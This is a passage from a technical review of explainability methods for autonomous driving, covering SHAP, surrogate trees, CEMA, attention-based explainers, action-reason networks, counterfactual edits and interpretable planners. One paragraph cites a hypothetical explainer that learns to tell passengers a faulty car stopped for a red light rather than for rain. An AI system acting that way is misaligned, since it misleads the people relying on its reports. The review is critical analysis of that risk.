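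The pedestrian and the light together add 0.1 more braking than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits this extra equally between them. A list of only the two shares doesn't show that the pedestrian and the light interact.

Shapley values also work when the pedestrian and the light are each enough to cause full braking. An engineer who removes one at a time is misled in this case, because the car still brakes fully after either removal. The Shapley calculation also includes the scene with neither, and assigns each half of the effect.

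The calculation needs every combination of inputs, so the work grows quickly. Two inputs have four combinations, but twenty have more than a million. In practice, researchers use SHAP, a family of methods by Lundberg and Lee that includes ways of estimating each input's share from fewer runs. They also have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. A road can have no pedestrian, but a car always has some speed, so an analyst who wants to leave the speed out has to replace it with other values, for instance from recorded drives. The shares then depend on which drives the analyst uses.

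The driving papers often combine SHAP with another interpretable model. Cui and colleagues used SHAP to find the features that mattered most to a network trained by reinforcement learning to follow another vehicle. They then trained a random forest on those features to explain the network's decisions. Li and colleagues devised a modified version of SHAP and applied it to a model of when drivers change lanes. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, the contributions assigned to each feature made sense as driving behaviour, but Li and colleagues did not show that their version helps people understand the model.

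### Planning: decision trees that imitate the planner

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. To use one as a surrogate, an engineer runs the planner in many situations and records what it does in each. A standard algorithm then builds a tree that reproduces as many of the recorded actions as possible. A very small tree might look like this:

- Is a pedestrian about to enter the lane? If yes, brake.
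- If no, is the light amber or red? If yes, brake.
- If no, keep going.

According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, Omeiza and colleagues used a tree-based method to answer "what", "why", "why not" and "what if" questions. To illustrate with the small tree above, suppose the car has braked for a pedestrian under an amber light. The answer to "What are you doing?" is the action at the end of the path. The answer to "Why?" is the condition that led there, that a pedestrian was about to enter the lane. For "Why didn't you keep going?", the engineer finds the path to "keep going" and reports which of its conditions failed. For "What would you do without the pedestrian?", the engineer changes the tree's first answer to "no" and follows the tree again, which leads to the light and then to braking.

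These answers describe the tree, and they apply to the planner only as far as it behaves the same way. An engineer can check how often the two match by running both on new situations. If they choose the same action in 940 of 1,000 cases, the tree's explanation is wrong for the other 60. It may also be wrong for some of the 940, because the planner could have reached the same action for a different reason.

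Kuznietsov and colleagues appear to discuss the same method, but they cite Omeiza's survey for it. Their description better fits an earlier paper by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, *Towards Accountability*, which presents a tree-based method for explaining driving behaviour and tests several types of explanation with 101 participants. The University of Oxford's *Daniel Omeiza* page lists it as a paper from the July 2021 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium.

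Kuznietsov and colleagues say the trees come from scene graphs and depend on features the researchers defined beforehand. They found the account too brief to judge how well the method would work in new situations. Atakishiyev and colleagues add that the tree matches observations to actions according to traffic rules. This could affect what the explanations mean, because a tree fitted to a planner's recorded choices would approximate the planner, while one fitted to the rules would show why an action was proper, which Kuznietsov and colleagues call justification.

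Mishra and colleagues connected their tree more directly to the decision-maker by building it from the situations that a trained route-planning agent met and the actions it chose. They added a visual display so that people could explore the tree. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that the display worked better than written explanations in tests with students and experts.

### Planning: simulating other worlds

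A tree treats each decision as a response to one situation, but in traffic a planner's choice depends on what other drivers do over several seconds and how they respond to the car. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CEMA, which is designed to explain such choices. It needs a recording of the scene, a question about something the car did, and a probabilistic model that can simulate the traffic forwards from any moment.

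In one example, a self-driving car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and begins to slow down. To explain the lane change, CEMA goes back to a moment before it and simulates the traffic many times from there. Because the model is probabilistic, the other vehicle slows down in some runs and keeps its speed in others, and the self-driving car changes lanes in only some of them. For each run, CEMA records whether the lane change happened, how all the vehicles moved, and how well the car did by its own measures, such as travel time.

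CEMA trains a simple, readable model, such as logistic regression, to predict whether the car changes lanes from the behaviour of the other vehicles. If another vehicle slows down in 50 of 100 runs, and the car changes lanes in 40 of those runs but only 10 of the others, the model gives the slowing a large weight. CEMA also divides each run into periods and ranks the causes separately for each, since a vehicle may matter early on and not later.

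CEMA explains the car's purpose by comparing rewards. If trips took 30 seconds on average with the lane change and 36 without it, CEMA can report that the car changed lanes to save time. When a user asks why that was faster, it can add that the other vehicle was slower and braking. Gyevnar and colleagues call the first answer teleological, because it gives a goal, and the second mechanistic. CEMA can also answer "why not?" questions, because users can ask about actions that occur only in the simulated runs.

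CEMA ranks causes by how strongly they correlate with the outcome across situations it simulates. Gyevnar and colleagues base this on Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noting which events go together with the outcome. CEMA's ranking is therefore partly a prediction of what a person would call the cause. The ranking also depends on the simulator, because CEMA effectively tests the simulated car's planner in new situations. If that planner is a substitute for the real one, the explanation describes the substitute.

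Gyevnar and colleagues first tested CEMA on simulated driving scenes that already had expert explanations. CEMA picked causes that agreed with the experts, even with many other vehicles present and when the number of simulations and the accuracy of the model varied. The scenes and explanations came from earlier work by Albrecht, who also worked on CEMA, and others, so this was not an independent benchmark.

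They then asked people to write explanations of the same kind of scene, and had others judge these alongside CEMA's. Kuznietsov and colleagues report more than 200 participants. On average, people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones, and reading them increased trust. The ratings show that CEMA's explanations are good by human standards, but the comparison with the experts is better evidence that it finds the right causes.

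### Control

Kuznietsov and colleagues list only two papers on control as a separate module in their four tables of methods, and neither is in the categories for monitoring and auxiliary explanations.

Dassanayake and colleagues studied a neural network that holds a vehicle in position despite outside disturbances. They recorded how the network's output signal changed over time and grouped similar responses. An engineer can then compare a new response with these groups and might find, for instance, that it resembles the network's usual reaction to a sudden push. The engineer still has to work out what each group means. Kuznietsov and colleagues complain that the paper does not specify the network, which makes its claims hard to reproduce. They call the vehicle autonomous without saying what kind it is, but holding position against disturbances is more typical of ships than of cars.

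Zheng and colleagues leave the neural controller unchanged and add a readable step after it that moves the network's command into a set of commands known to be safe. If the network's command is to accelerate when only braking at 2 m/s² or harder is safe, the step changes it to braking. An engineer can see the original command, the limit and the correction, but not why the network produced an unsafe command.

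Kuznietsov and colleagues do not say why control gets so little attention. One likely reason is that many controllers need no explainer, because they are short formulas. A simple one might be:

steering angle = 0.2 × distance from the path + 0.5 × error in direction

If the car is 0.5 m off its path and pointing 0.1 radians in the wrong direction, the steering angle is 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.15 radians, and anyone can see how much each error contributed. Such a controller needs no separate explanation, but the same isn't true of neural controllers, which Kuznietsov and colleagues say are being researched intensively. Part of the gap in work on explaining control may also come from how papers are classified. For example, Cultrera and colleagues' attention map explains a steering angle, but it counts as work on end-to-end driving because the network starts from a camera image.

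The neglect of control matters most when the other modules work correctly. Suppose perception detects the pedestrian in time and the planner commands braking at 6 m/s², but the controller achieves only 4 m/s² on a wet road. From a speed of 12 m/s, the car needs 18 m to stop instead of 12 m. A heat map over the pedestrian and a sentence explaining the planner's decision would both be correct, but neither would help an investigator find out why the car stopped six metres beyond the planned point.

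## How are explanations attached to end-to-end driving networks?

An end-to-end driving network has no separate planner or detector to attach an explainer to. Before large language models were used for much of this work, researchers added explanations in four main ways. They trained a second network to write about the driving, gave the driving network an extra output for reasons, had it produce a map as a step towards its decision, or altered the camera image until the decision changed. The car's action depends on the explanation only when the network plans from the map.

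### A second network that writes the sentence

The driving network by Kim and colleagues converts its camera frames into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, with 64 numbers describing each region. It gives every region an attention weight and passes the weighted sum to a recurrent network, which outputs an acceleration and a change of course. Training minimises this total:

driving error = (acceleration error)² + (course error)² + λ × (entropy of the attention weights)

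Entropy is high when the attention weights are spread over the whole image and low when a few regions have most of the weight. Increasing λ, the strength of the entropy penalty, therefore concentrates attention on fewer regions, but it makes the driving predictions worse. The average error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s² with no entropy penalty, 2.68 with λ at 100 and 5.02 with λ at 1,000.

To train the sentence generator, Kim and colleagues collected BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a set of 6,984 dashboard videos with more than 77 hours of human driving. Online workers marked over 26,000 actions in the videos. For each action, they typed what the driver did in one box and why in another.

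The strictly tied generator receives the controller's own weighted sums and has no other view of the road. For the loosely tied one, training adds a penalty when its attention weights differ from the controller's:

penalty = λ × sum over regions of [controller's weight × log(controller's weight ÷ generator's weight)]

For example, the controller might give weights of 0.7 to a traffic light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a van. If the generator's weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum is about 0.04. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is about 1.17. The penalty encourages the generator to use the same regions as the controller, but it doesn't measure whether the words describe those regions, so a generator with most of its weight on the traffic light could still write that traffic is heavy.

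Because the controller was already frozen, training could adapt the explanation generator to the controller but could not change the controller. Removing the generator would not change how the car drives.

Kim and colleagues compared the generated reasons with the workers' reasons using CIDEr, which scores overlapping phrases and gives more credit to distinctive ones. The untied generator scored 62.0, the best strictly tied one 66.1 and the best loosely tied one 69.5. However, the entropy penalty had concentrated the controller's attention for both of those tied generators, but not for the untied one. Without that penalty, the tied generators scored only 62.2 and 64.2, so most of the improvement appeared only when the controller's attention was also concentrated.

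The human judges accepted between 91% and 94% of the generated descriptions of what the car was doing, but only between 62% and 66% of the explanations of why it was doing it.

A generator that is given the action can also score fairly well by producing a typical reason for it. Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate some of the videos, and in 165 intervals both gave the same description of the action. The two workers' reasons matched each other with a CIDEr score of about 201. A reason taken from a different video with the same action description still scored about 137. Since the generator receives the controller's predicted commands, it can get some of this score without using the image well.

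The workers' reasons also explain what the human driver did. If the driver braked and the network predicted acceleration, the generator is still trained to produce the reason for braking.

### An explainer with no access to the driver

Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering*, used completely separate models to drive and to explain. They trained a driving agent by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and recorded its trips. They then took a network that answers questions about ordinary photographs and trained it further on 250 frames from the recordings. The network receives one frame and a question such as "Why is the car turning to the left?", and picks an answer from a list of about a thousand.

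The explainer has no access to the driving policy, including its internal values and steering commands. It receives only a question in which a person has already named the action. Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that they build explanations "independent of an agent's decisions", and that such explanations may not reflect how the agent decided.

On 100 new frames, 20 for each of five actions, the network gave the expected answer 80 times. All 20 mistakes were on ordinary left turns, which it mostly treated as right turns even though the question contained the word "left". Atakishiyev and colleagues used only five questions, each with a single correct answer, so a lookup table from questions to answers would have scored 100 without any image. For example, the answer to "Why is the car going straight?" was always that the road is clear.

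The expected answers aren't necessarily the agent's reasons either. At T-junctions, the expected answer for a left turn was that there was no obstacle on the right and the car could turn safely. But the car turned left instead of right because the agent's task was to follow a route that a planning algorithm had set in advance.

A separate explainer could become even less faithful if its developers trained it on passengers' reactions. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a faulty car that stops whenever it rains. Passengers prefer to hear that it stopped for a red light, so the explainer learns to tell them that. Gomes and colleagues expect explanations to remain truthful if developers build them into the driving model instead.

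### One network that outputs an action and a reason

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced free-text explanations with a checklist. Their network takes a camera image and marks which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right. Going left or right includes both turns and lane changes. The network also marks which of 21 reasons apply, such as a green traffic light or a solid line on the left.

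Xu and colleagues trained the network on BDD-OIA (BDD Object Induced Actions), a dataset they made for the purpose. It has 22,924 five-second clips, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Online workers labelled the possible actions and the reasons for them. The clips come from BDD100K, a larger collection of driving videos, although Kuznietsov and colleagues describe them as a selection from BDD-X. The network uses only the last frame of each clip. It outputs a list of actions a car could take, not a command, so it doesn't drive.

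An object detector first proposes objects in the image. Another part of the network summarises the whole scene, and a selector uses both to choose the ten objects most likely to affect the driving. The network combines them into one list of numbers, the shared features, from which its final layers calculate both the actions and the reasons. Training minimises a weighted total:

total error = action error + λ × reason error

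Xu and colleagues varied λ and measured the results with the F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and false ones. If an image has three correct reasons and the network marks one of them and one wrong reason, its F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.4.

| Weight on reasons (λ) | F1 for actions | F1 for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions only) | 0.675 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.371 |
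| 1 | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| Reasons only | – | 0.418 |

Learning to predict the reasons for actions improved how well the network predicted the actions, most of all for going left, where F1 rose from 0.419 to 0.630. Xu and colleagues say this is because the reasons teach the network the causal relation between an object and an action. They may be right about training, because a network that has to report red lights has to develop features that represent them, and it can then use those features to choose actions.

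But the result doesn't show that the reason the network reports for an image determined the action. The action and the reported reason can depend on different things, as in the earlier example of the car that brakes for an amber light while its screen names a pedestrian. The final layers might base "stop" on a shared feature that represents the light and "pedestrian" on another that represents the person.

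Measurements by Xu and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen in practice. A network that learned no actions (last row of the table) labelled reasons almost as well as the full network. Xu and colleagues also trained a version that used only the summary of the scene, without the features of individual objects. Its F1 for actions was 0.704, compared with 0.734 for the full network, while its F1 for reasons was almost the same, at 0.419 compared with 0.422. Object details seem to have helped with actions but hardly at all with reasons. This evidence is indirect because it compares separately trained networks.

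In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) object that earlier networks of this kind produce reasons without any information about the selected action. Their network combines image features at several scales, applies attention to them and calculates a probability for each of the four actions. It then feeds those probabilities, along with the image features, into the layers that select the reasons.

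The reason now depends on the action, but the network still chooses the action without using the reason. On BDD-OIA it scored 0.551 for reasons, well above the 0.422 of Xu and colleagues, and 0.710 for actions, slightly below their 0.734. Training on reasons had improved action prediction in 2020, but here a version trained on actions alone scored about the same, at 0.713.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues then trained the reason layers with the correct actions instead of the predicted ones, and F1 for reasons rose to 0.607. They conclude that giving a network the correct decision helps it produce an accurate explanation. "Accurate" here means that the reasons match the workers' labels, and the action already indicates which labels are likely. A network that receives "stop" can favour red lights and obstacles over clear roads as reasons. If the action is wrong, the same connection could lead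 the network to choose reasons that fit the mistake.

They also propose a joint F1 score, which counts a prediction as correct only if both the action and the reason match the labels and the pair makes sense. Their network scored 0.487. The score can detect contradictions, and they show two examples. In one image, the network correctly marked a right turn as possible but gave "no lane on the right" as a reason. In another, it correctly reported an obstacle on the left but still marked a left turn as possible. The second case is hard to explain if the reported reasons guide the actions. But even a high joint score wouldn't show that they do, because both outputs can match the labels without either depending on the other.

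The heat maps are made by applying Grad-CAM to an equal mixture of the action and reason scores. A region can turn red because it affected either score, and the maps don't show which. Separate maps would at least show whether the two outputs responded to the same parts of the image.

*VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that generates text before it chooses an action. GPT-4V, a large model that handles images and text, describes the objects in a BDD-OIA image, and the system processes the image and the descriptions in separate branches. An activation map then identifies the objects and the description that contributed most to each action. For one decision to stop, it selected a pedestrian crossing in front of the car and did not select an incorrect description of a parked vehicle. The text can influence the action, but the system still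 uses the activation map, a heat-map method, to choose which text to show.

### A map in the middle

An end-to-end network can also produce a map of the car's surroundings as an intermediate output. A semantic map, usually drawn from above, labels each part of the scene with a category such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. An occupancy map divides the area around the car into cells and gives the probability that each is occupied, now or a moment later. A person can check either map against the video.

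How much such a map explains depends on whether the planning part of the network uses it. A simple planner might compare possible paths by cost:

cost = 10 × (highest occupancy on the path) + seconds lost

Suppose a pedestrian is stepping into the lane, and the map gives a cell ahead an occupancy of 0.7. Driving on has a penalty of 10 × 0.7, or 7. Stopping loses three seconds and crosses no cell above 0.05, so its penalty is 3.5, and the planner stops the car. If an engineer changes only the 0.7 to 0.1, the penalty for driving on falls to 1 and the car continues. In this design the map caused the stop, and the engineer can find the responsible cell by changing values in this way.

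In the other design, the network calculates a set of internal features and sends them to two branches, one that draws the map and one that outputs the trajectory. Editing the map doesn't change the trajectory, because the planner never receives the map. A passenger who saw the maps from both designs on a screen couldn't tell which one the car was using.

Some networks could fall in between. If the planner receives both the map and the internal features, information about the pedestrian can reach it by either route, so the car might stop even after the engineer has erased the pedestrian from the map. Designers have a reason to include the internal features, since Xu and colleagues point out that, by the data processing theorem, an intermediate step can lose information from the camera image but can't add any.

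Hosseini Azad and colleagues mention a driving model called HIIL, which combines a readable bird's-eye-view map with a steering angle. For a model like this, an engineer should ask whether the later layers use the map itself or the features used to draw it. The answer is clearer in Liu and colleagues' modular system, where the planner uses the map of likely destinations.

Even a map that the planner uses can mislead someone who sees only a simplified version. Many displays would colour a cell only if its occupancy is above some threshold, such as 0.5. A cell at 0.4 would look empty, but the penalty for driving through it would be 4, more than the 3.5 for stopping, so the car would stop for no reason the passenger could see.

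### Editing the scene until the decision changes

Counterfactual methods change the driving model's input without changing the model itself. The simplest version removes one object from the scene. A review by Atakishiyev and colleagues describes work by Li and colleagues in which this changed the model's output from "Stop" to "Go". Newer methods use an image-generating network to find an edit that changes the decision.

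STEEX, by Jacob and colleagues, changes the appearance of things in the scene but keeps the layout. A user chooses a category, such as traffic lights, and the method looks for a change within it that reverses the driving model's decision. OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, extends the approach to individual objects. In both, the user's choice limits what the method can find. If the user picks traffic lights and the model was responding to a van, the method may find a change to the light that works without revealing that a smaller change to the van would too.

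Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, let a heat map choose where to edit. Grad-CAM first scores the parts of the image that influenced the decision. A generator then receives the image, the heat map and the desired decision, and produces an edited image. During training, a second network tries to tell edited images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. The generator also has to turn each edited image back into the original, which discourages needless changes. A further penalty applies to changes outside the highlighted areas:

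penalty = sum over pixels of [size of the change × (1 − heat-map score)]

Changing a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty if the pixel's score is 0.9, and 0.45 if its score is 0.1.

Samadi and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on BDD-OIA, not a complete driving system. The classifier labels street images "move forward" or "stop/slow down". The edits produced the desired decision in 93.8% of cases, compared with about 56% for the better of two general image-editing networks. They quote success rates of 97.3% for STEEX and 96.1% for OCTET from those methods' own papers. SAFE's images scored as more realistic than those from STEEX and OCTET, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate papers.

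Explanations that edit the image are more closely tied to the model than a generated sentence is, because the model has to process the edited image and change its decision. In one example, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light, and the decision changed from "stop" to "go". It is less certain which edits caused the change, and the green light alone may have been enough. To find out, an engineer would have to test the six combinations of only one or two edits.

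Samadi and colleagues also note that SAFE's edits fall on relevant objects, which they take as a sign that the classifier has learned to focus on the right things. But the penalty pushes the edits towards the areas that Grad-CAM highlights. If Grad-CAM doesn't highlight something the classifier relies on, SAFE is unlikely to edit it.

A more basic risk is that the generator produces an impossible scene. Samadi and colleagues warn that generative networks often do this with complex images such as street scenes. A half-erased van may leave a smear on the road, or a traffic light may appear where none would stand. The classifier has probably never processed such an image, and its decision may change because of the smear rather than the van's removal. The usual realism scores don't rule this out. FID, one of the measures Samadi and colleagues use, compares the statistics of a whole set of generated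 images with those of real ones, so a set can score well even if some of its scenes are impossible.

The table below lists the four designs, with separate rows where the connection to the driving differs.

| Design | Trained with the driver? | When does it run? | Does the action depend on the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text generator, tied to the driver's attention | No, after it | After the decision | No |
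| Separate question answerer | No | After the decision | No |
| Joint prediction of action and reason | Yes | With the decision, or just after it if the action feeds the reason | No, though learning reasons can change the shared features |
| Map that is only displayed | Usually | Alongside the decision | No |
| Map that the planner uses | Together or in stages | Before the decision | Yes, but only partly if other features bypass the map |
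| Counterfactual images | No, after it | After the decision | No, but the driver must process the edited image |

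## Why are explanations so often added to a model instead of built into it?

Of the 20 methods for end-to-end driving that Kuznietsov and colleagues tabulate, 18 produce auxiliary explanations, two use a surrogate model and none is interpretable by design. The reviews give some of the reasons for this preference, and other sources support a few of them with measurements, but at least one reason that sounds obvious is mostly inference.

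### Reasons for attaching an explanation

Methods that add explanations to a model work with almost any network. Kuznietsov and colleagues list this as an advantage of auxiliary explanations, and they say that post-hoc methods work regardless of how the model represents information. But in the same review, they criticize attention-based methods for being highly specific to one model and requiring detailed knowledge of its architecture.

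The review also says that auxiliary explanations add little computation because they are by-products of the decision. That is true of attention weights, which the network has to calculate anyway, but not of methods that run the network thousands of times, such as the one Schinagl and colleagues apply to laser points. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) timed one planner with and without an explanation module. The planner took 246 milliseconds per step with the module and 251 without it, a difference well within the normal variation between runs.

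Adding an explainer to a finished model also doesn't change how the car drives. Zablocki and colleagues say that post-hoc methods interpret a black box "without conceding any predictive performance", which is necessarily true if the explainer only reads from a frozen network. This plausibly suits researchers whose papers are judged by a benchmark score.

Ready-made tools also make explanations easier to add. Kuznietsov and colleagues name SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single decision), but list them as an advantage of surrogate models. Habit may matter as much. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, though this claim is about the whole field rather than driving.

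Interpretable models take expert work to design. Kuznietsov and colleagues write that in perception, someone has to define the concepts the network should represent, which is difficult, and often has to label a dataset with them. In planning, engineers build features or manoeuvres by hand, and can build their own mistakes and biases into the model. Some explainers that are added to a model also need a lot of human work. For example, the sentence generator by Kim and colleagues learned from thousands of explanations that people had typed. Heat maps and attention weights most clearly reduce this work.

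Finally, a manufacturer may be unable to change a finished module because the supplier refuses to open it, or may not want to repeat its safety tests after retraining. This is largely inference. Zablocki and colleagues come closest to making this argument when they point out that counterfactual explanations need no access to the model's internals or training data. In *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) write that industrial driving software often has a heat-map method attached to a frozen perception network, but they cite only the papers that introduced the methods, so their claim about industry remains an assertion.

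### Concepts in the middle of a perception network

One way to build the explanation in is a concept bottleneck, a design by Koh and colleagues that *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes. The network has two parts in sequence:

concepts = f(image)

output = g(concepts)

The part called g receives only the concepts, which have names that people understand. Koh and colleagues used the design to grade arthritis from knee images. A person can read the estimated concepts, change one by hand and get a new output without retraining.

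In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) apply a similar idea to segmentation, the task of labelling every part of an image. They align each channel (a grid of activity) in one layer with a visual concept, such as a torso, a door or metal. An engineer who wants to know why the network labelled part of a poster "person" can check whether the torso channel was active there.

*Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, 2020) describes the loss of accuracy in an earlier version as negligible. But it also notes that the part of the network behind the bottleneck is highly non-linear and therefore hard to study. An engineer can see which concepts the network found but can't easily follow how it combined them.

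A linear layer would solve that. Suppose a network scores "cyclist" like this:

cyclist score = 2 × torso + 2 × wheel + 1 × helmet

If the three concepts have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 1.8 + 1.6 + 0.5, or 3.9. Setting the wheel to zero removes 1.6 and lowers the score to 2.3, so the change is easy to follow. But a wheel adds the same amount whether it is under a torso or on a parked car. Marcos makes this objection to an earlier linear design, in which each concept contributes independently of the others. His own model groups a few concepts at a time and predicts from the strongest groups, which allows some interaction while keeping the calculation short.

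Defining and labelling concepts may also be taking less work. Losch and colleagues can insert their layers into already trained networks, and they report that inspectability, by a measure they devised, rose up to sixfold. In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, they propose both supervised and unsupervised layers. The unsupervised ones should need fewer labels, though someone still has to work out what their channels mean.

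None of this shows how a car would drive with such a network. Kuznietsov and colleagues list street photographs as the test material, and a small loss in segmentation accuracy could be harmless or could come from errors on distant pedestrians. They also describe a more cautious use of a concept bottleneck by Keser and colleagues, in which an ordinary black-box detector still makes the detections and the bottleneck model checks whether they are plausible.

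### Tree search over named manoeuvres

In planning, an interpretable design can limit the car to a short list of manoeuvres with names, such as "stop" or "change lane left". Monte Carlo tree search then looks for a good sequence. The planner chooses a manoeuvre, simulates it together with the predicted movements of other road users, chooses another, and scores the outcome after a few seconds. It repeats this many times and spends more of its simulations on branches that have scored well. For the car approaching a pedestrian, the first level of the tree might look like this after 200 simulations:

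| First manoeuvre | Simulations | Collisions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 130 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change lane left | 50 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Keep going | 20 | 12 | −0.9 |

A person can read in the tree that the planner rejected "keep going" because it led to a collision in 12 of 20 simulations. The planner used these numbers to choose, so they explain its choice faithfully without a second model. The explanation doesn't cover the predictions used in the simulations. If a neural network wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would step out, the tree will still show a sensible response to that prediction.

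Kuznietsov and colleagues say the method requires a lot of computation. Four manoeuvres can be arranged into 256 different four-step sequences. If three nearby vehicles each have three likely destinations, trying every sequence against every combination would take 6,912 simulations. The search avoids most of these, but it has to run again every time the car replans. The planner is also limited to its list of manoeuvres, so it can't edge half a metre over the line to pass a cyclist unless an engineer included that option.

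The review gives little evidence of how well these planners drive. It lists only selected simulated scenarios as tests and gives no scores comparing them with a black-box planner.

Even an interpretable planner can be given a separate explainer, as when CEMA was built on one of these tree-search planners. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that analysing interpretable systems takes significant expertise in AI, so a tree that satisfies an engineer may be of no use to a passenger.

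### A planner that learns driving rules

The planner by Ye and colleagues looks like a way to avoid choosing between good driving and explanation. It builds on Diffusion Planner, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a trajectory remains. The original network learned only by imitating human drivers. Ye and colleagues kept its parameters frozen, added small trainable layers, and trained those with a new total:

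training error = imitation error + 0.004 × weighted sum of six rule costs

The six rules cover collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, physically possible motion, comfort and progress towards the destination. Each is a formula that engineers can read. The collision rule, for example, requires this gap:

safe gap = 0.5 m + 0.8 s × closing speed + (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²)

If the car is closing on a pedestrian at 4 m/s, the safe gap is 0.5 + 3.2 + 2, or 5.7 m. A plan that leaves 5 m is 0.7 m short and has a penalty of about (0.7 ÷ 0.5)², or roughly 2. A plan that leaves 6 m has a penalty near zero.

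Ye and colleagues tested the planner in nuPlan, a driving simulation based on recorded traffic. In these tests, the other vehicles react to the car. Higher scores are better.

| Test set | Planner | Overall | Collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Diffusion Planner | 82.70 | 92.98 | 96.60 |
| Validation | With rules | 81.37 | 94.01 | 94.90 |
| Random | Diffusion Planner | 82.82 | 94.06 | 97.70 |
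| Random | With rules | 84.48 | 96.36 | 96.93 |
| Hard | Diffusion Planner | 68.94 | 86.95 | 92.65 |
| Hard | With rules | 70.62 | 92.10 | 90.07 |

The rules made the car safer but slightly slower to reach its destination. On the hard set, the same extra training without rules raised the collision score to only 88.42, so most of the improvement there comes from the rules. The new planner's overall score is higher in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. When the other vehicles don't react, it is higher on the random set and lower on the other two sets. Ye and colleagues report one random seed for training, and all the overall differences in the table are under two points.

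These scores compare a planner with rules to one without them. The network that produces the trajectory is opaque in both, so the scores don't show how a readable planner would compare with an opaque one. The readable part is a separate small network that outputs six numbers, one "pressure" for each rule. Ye and colleagues trained it after the planner was finished and frozen, and it doesn't alter the trajectory. Judged by when it was built, it is an attached explainer, even though it runs in the same planning cycle.

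Each pressure estimates a gradient, which is how much a rule's cost would change if the trajectory shifted slightly. This is narrower than identifying the rule that made the car act as it did. The gradient depends on the trajectory, the scene and the movements of other road users, so its exact value would be the same for any planner that produced that trajectory, even one never trained on rules. The gradient is also close to zero when a plan comfortably satisfies a rule. If the car stops well short of a pedestrian, the collision pressure should therefore be low, even though the car stopped because of the pedestrian. The pressure to make progress could well be the highest of the six.

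The numbers are more useful as a warning that a plan still conflicts with some rule, though so far they are weak even for that. The small network and the exact calculation agreed on the dominant rule in about 71% of moments, and the average correlation between the pressures and the risks that followed was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Ye and colleagues leave tests by intervention to future work.

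### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

The best-known case against adding explanations to a model is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Rudin argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm, and that people should design interpretable models instead.

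In the summary of a 2020 talk, Rudin said that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and can mislead, while an interpretable model comes with an explanation that is faithful to what it computes. Most people would accept an unreliable explanation only if they got something in return, and they expect to get accuracy. In the published version of her paper, Rudin calls it a myth "that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". That claim is fairly modest, because one good interpretable model is enough to show that a trade-off isn't necessary. She goes further in the 2020 summary, saying that interpretable models do not seem to lose any accuracy for high-stakes decisions, and that people who understand a model can find its faults and make it more accurate.

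*The Secrets of Machine Learning* adds that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and that it is unclear whether it ever is. Machine learning developed around low-stakes problems such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. In high-stakes decisions, even one false negative, such as a missed pedestrian, may be too many.

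The usual reply to Rudin is that her best cases use structured data. A model for a medical or criminal-justice decision may have inputs such as age or number of previous offences, and a short rule over such inputs can be both accurate and readable. Camera images and laser scans are different because, as Zablocki and colleagues point out, a single pixel or laser point means nothing alone. A rule such as "brake if pixel 40,212 is darker than 0.3" is as opaque as a neural network. However, Rudin's own examples include computer vision. The reply is also weaker for a separate planner than for perception, because a planner receives the kind of named inputs her argument favours, such as positions, speeds and the colour of the traffic light.

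The driving results don't settle the dispute. The semantic bottleneck supports Rudin in the hardest case, camera images, where it reportedly loses almost no accuracy, but the non-linear part that follows it is not interpretable in her sense. The traffic-sign classifier by Chaghazardi and colleagues is a better example because its rule is readable, but signs, unlike pedestrians, are standardised shapes in a few colours. Her argument should be strongest in planning, but the tree-search planners have not been compared with a good black box, and the rule-trained planner is itself a black box. Ye and colleagues compare it only with other learned planners and a replay of the human driver, so their results can't show how a fully readable planner would perform.

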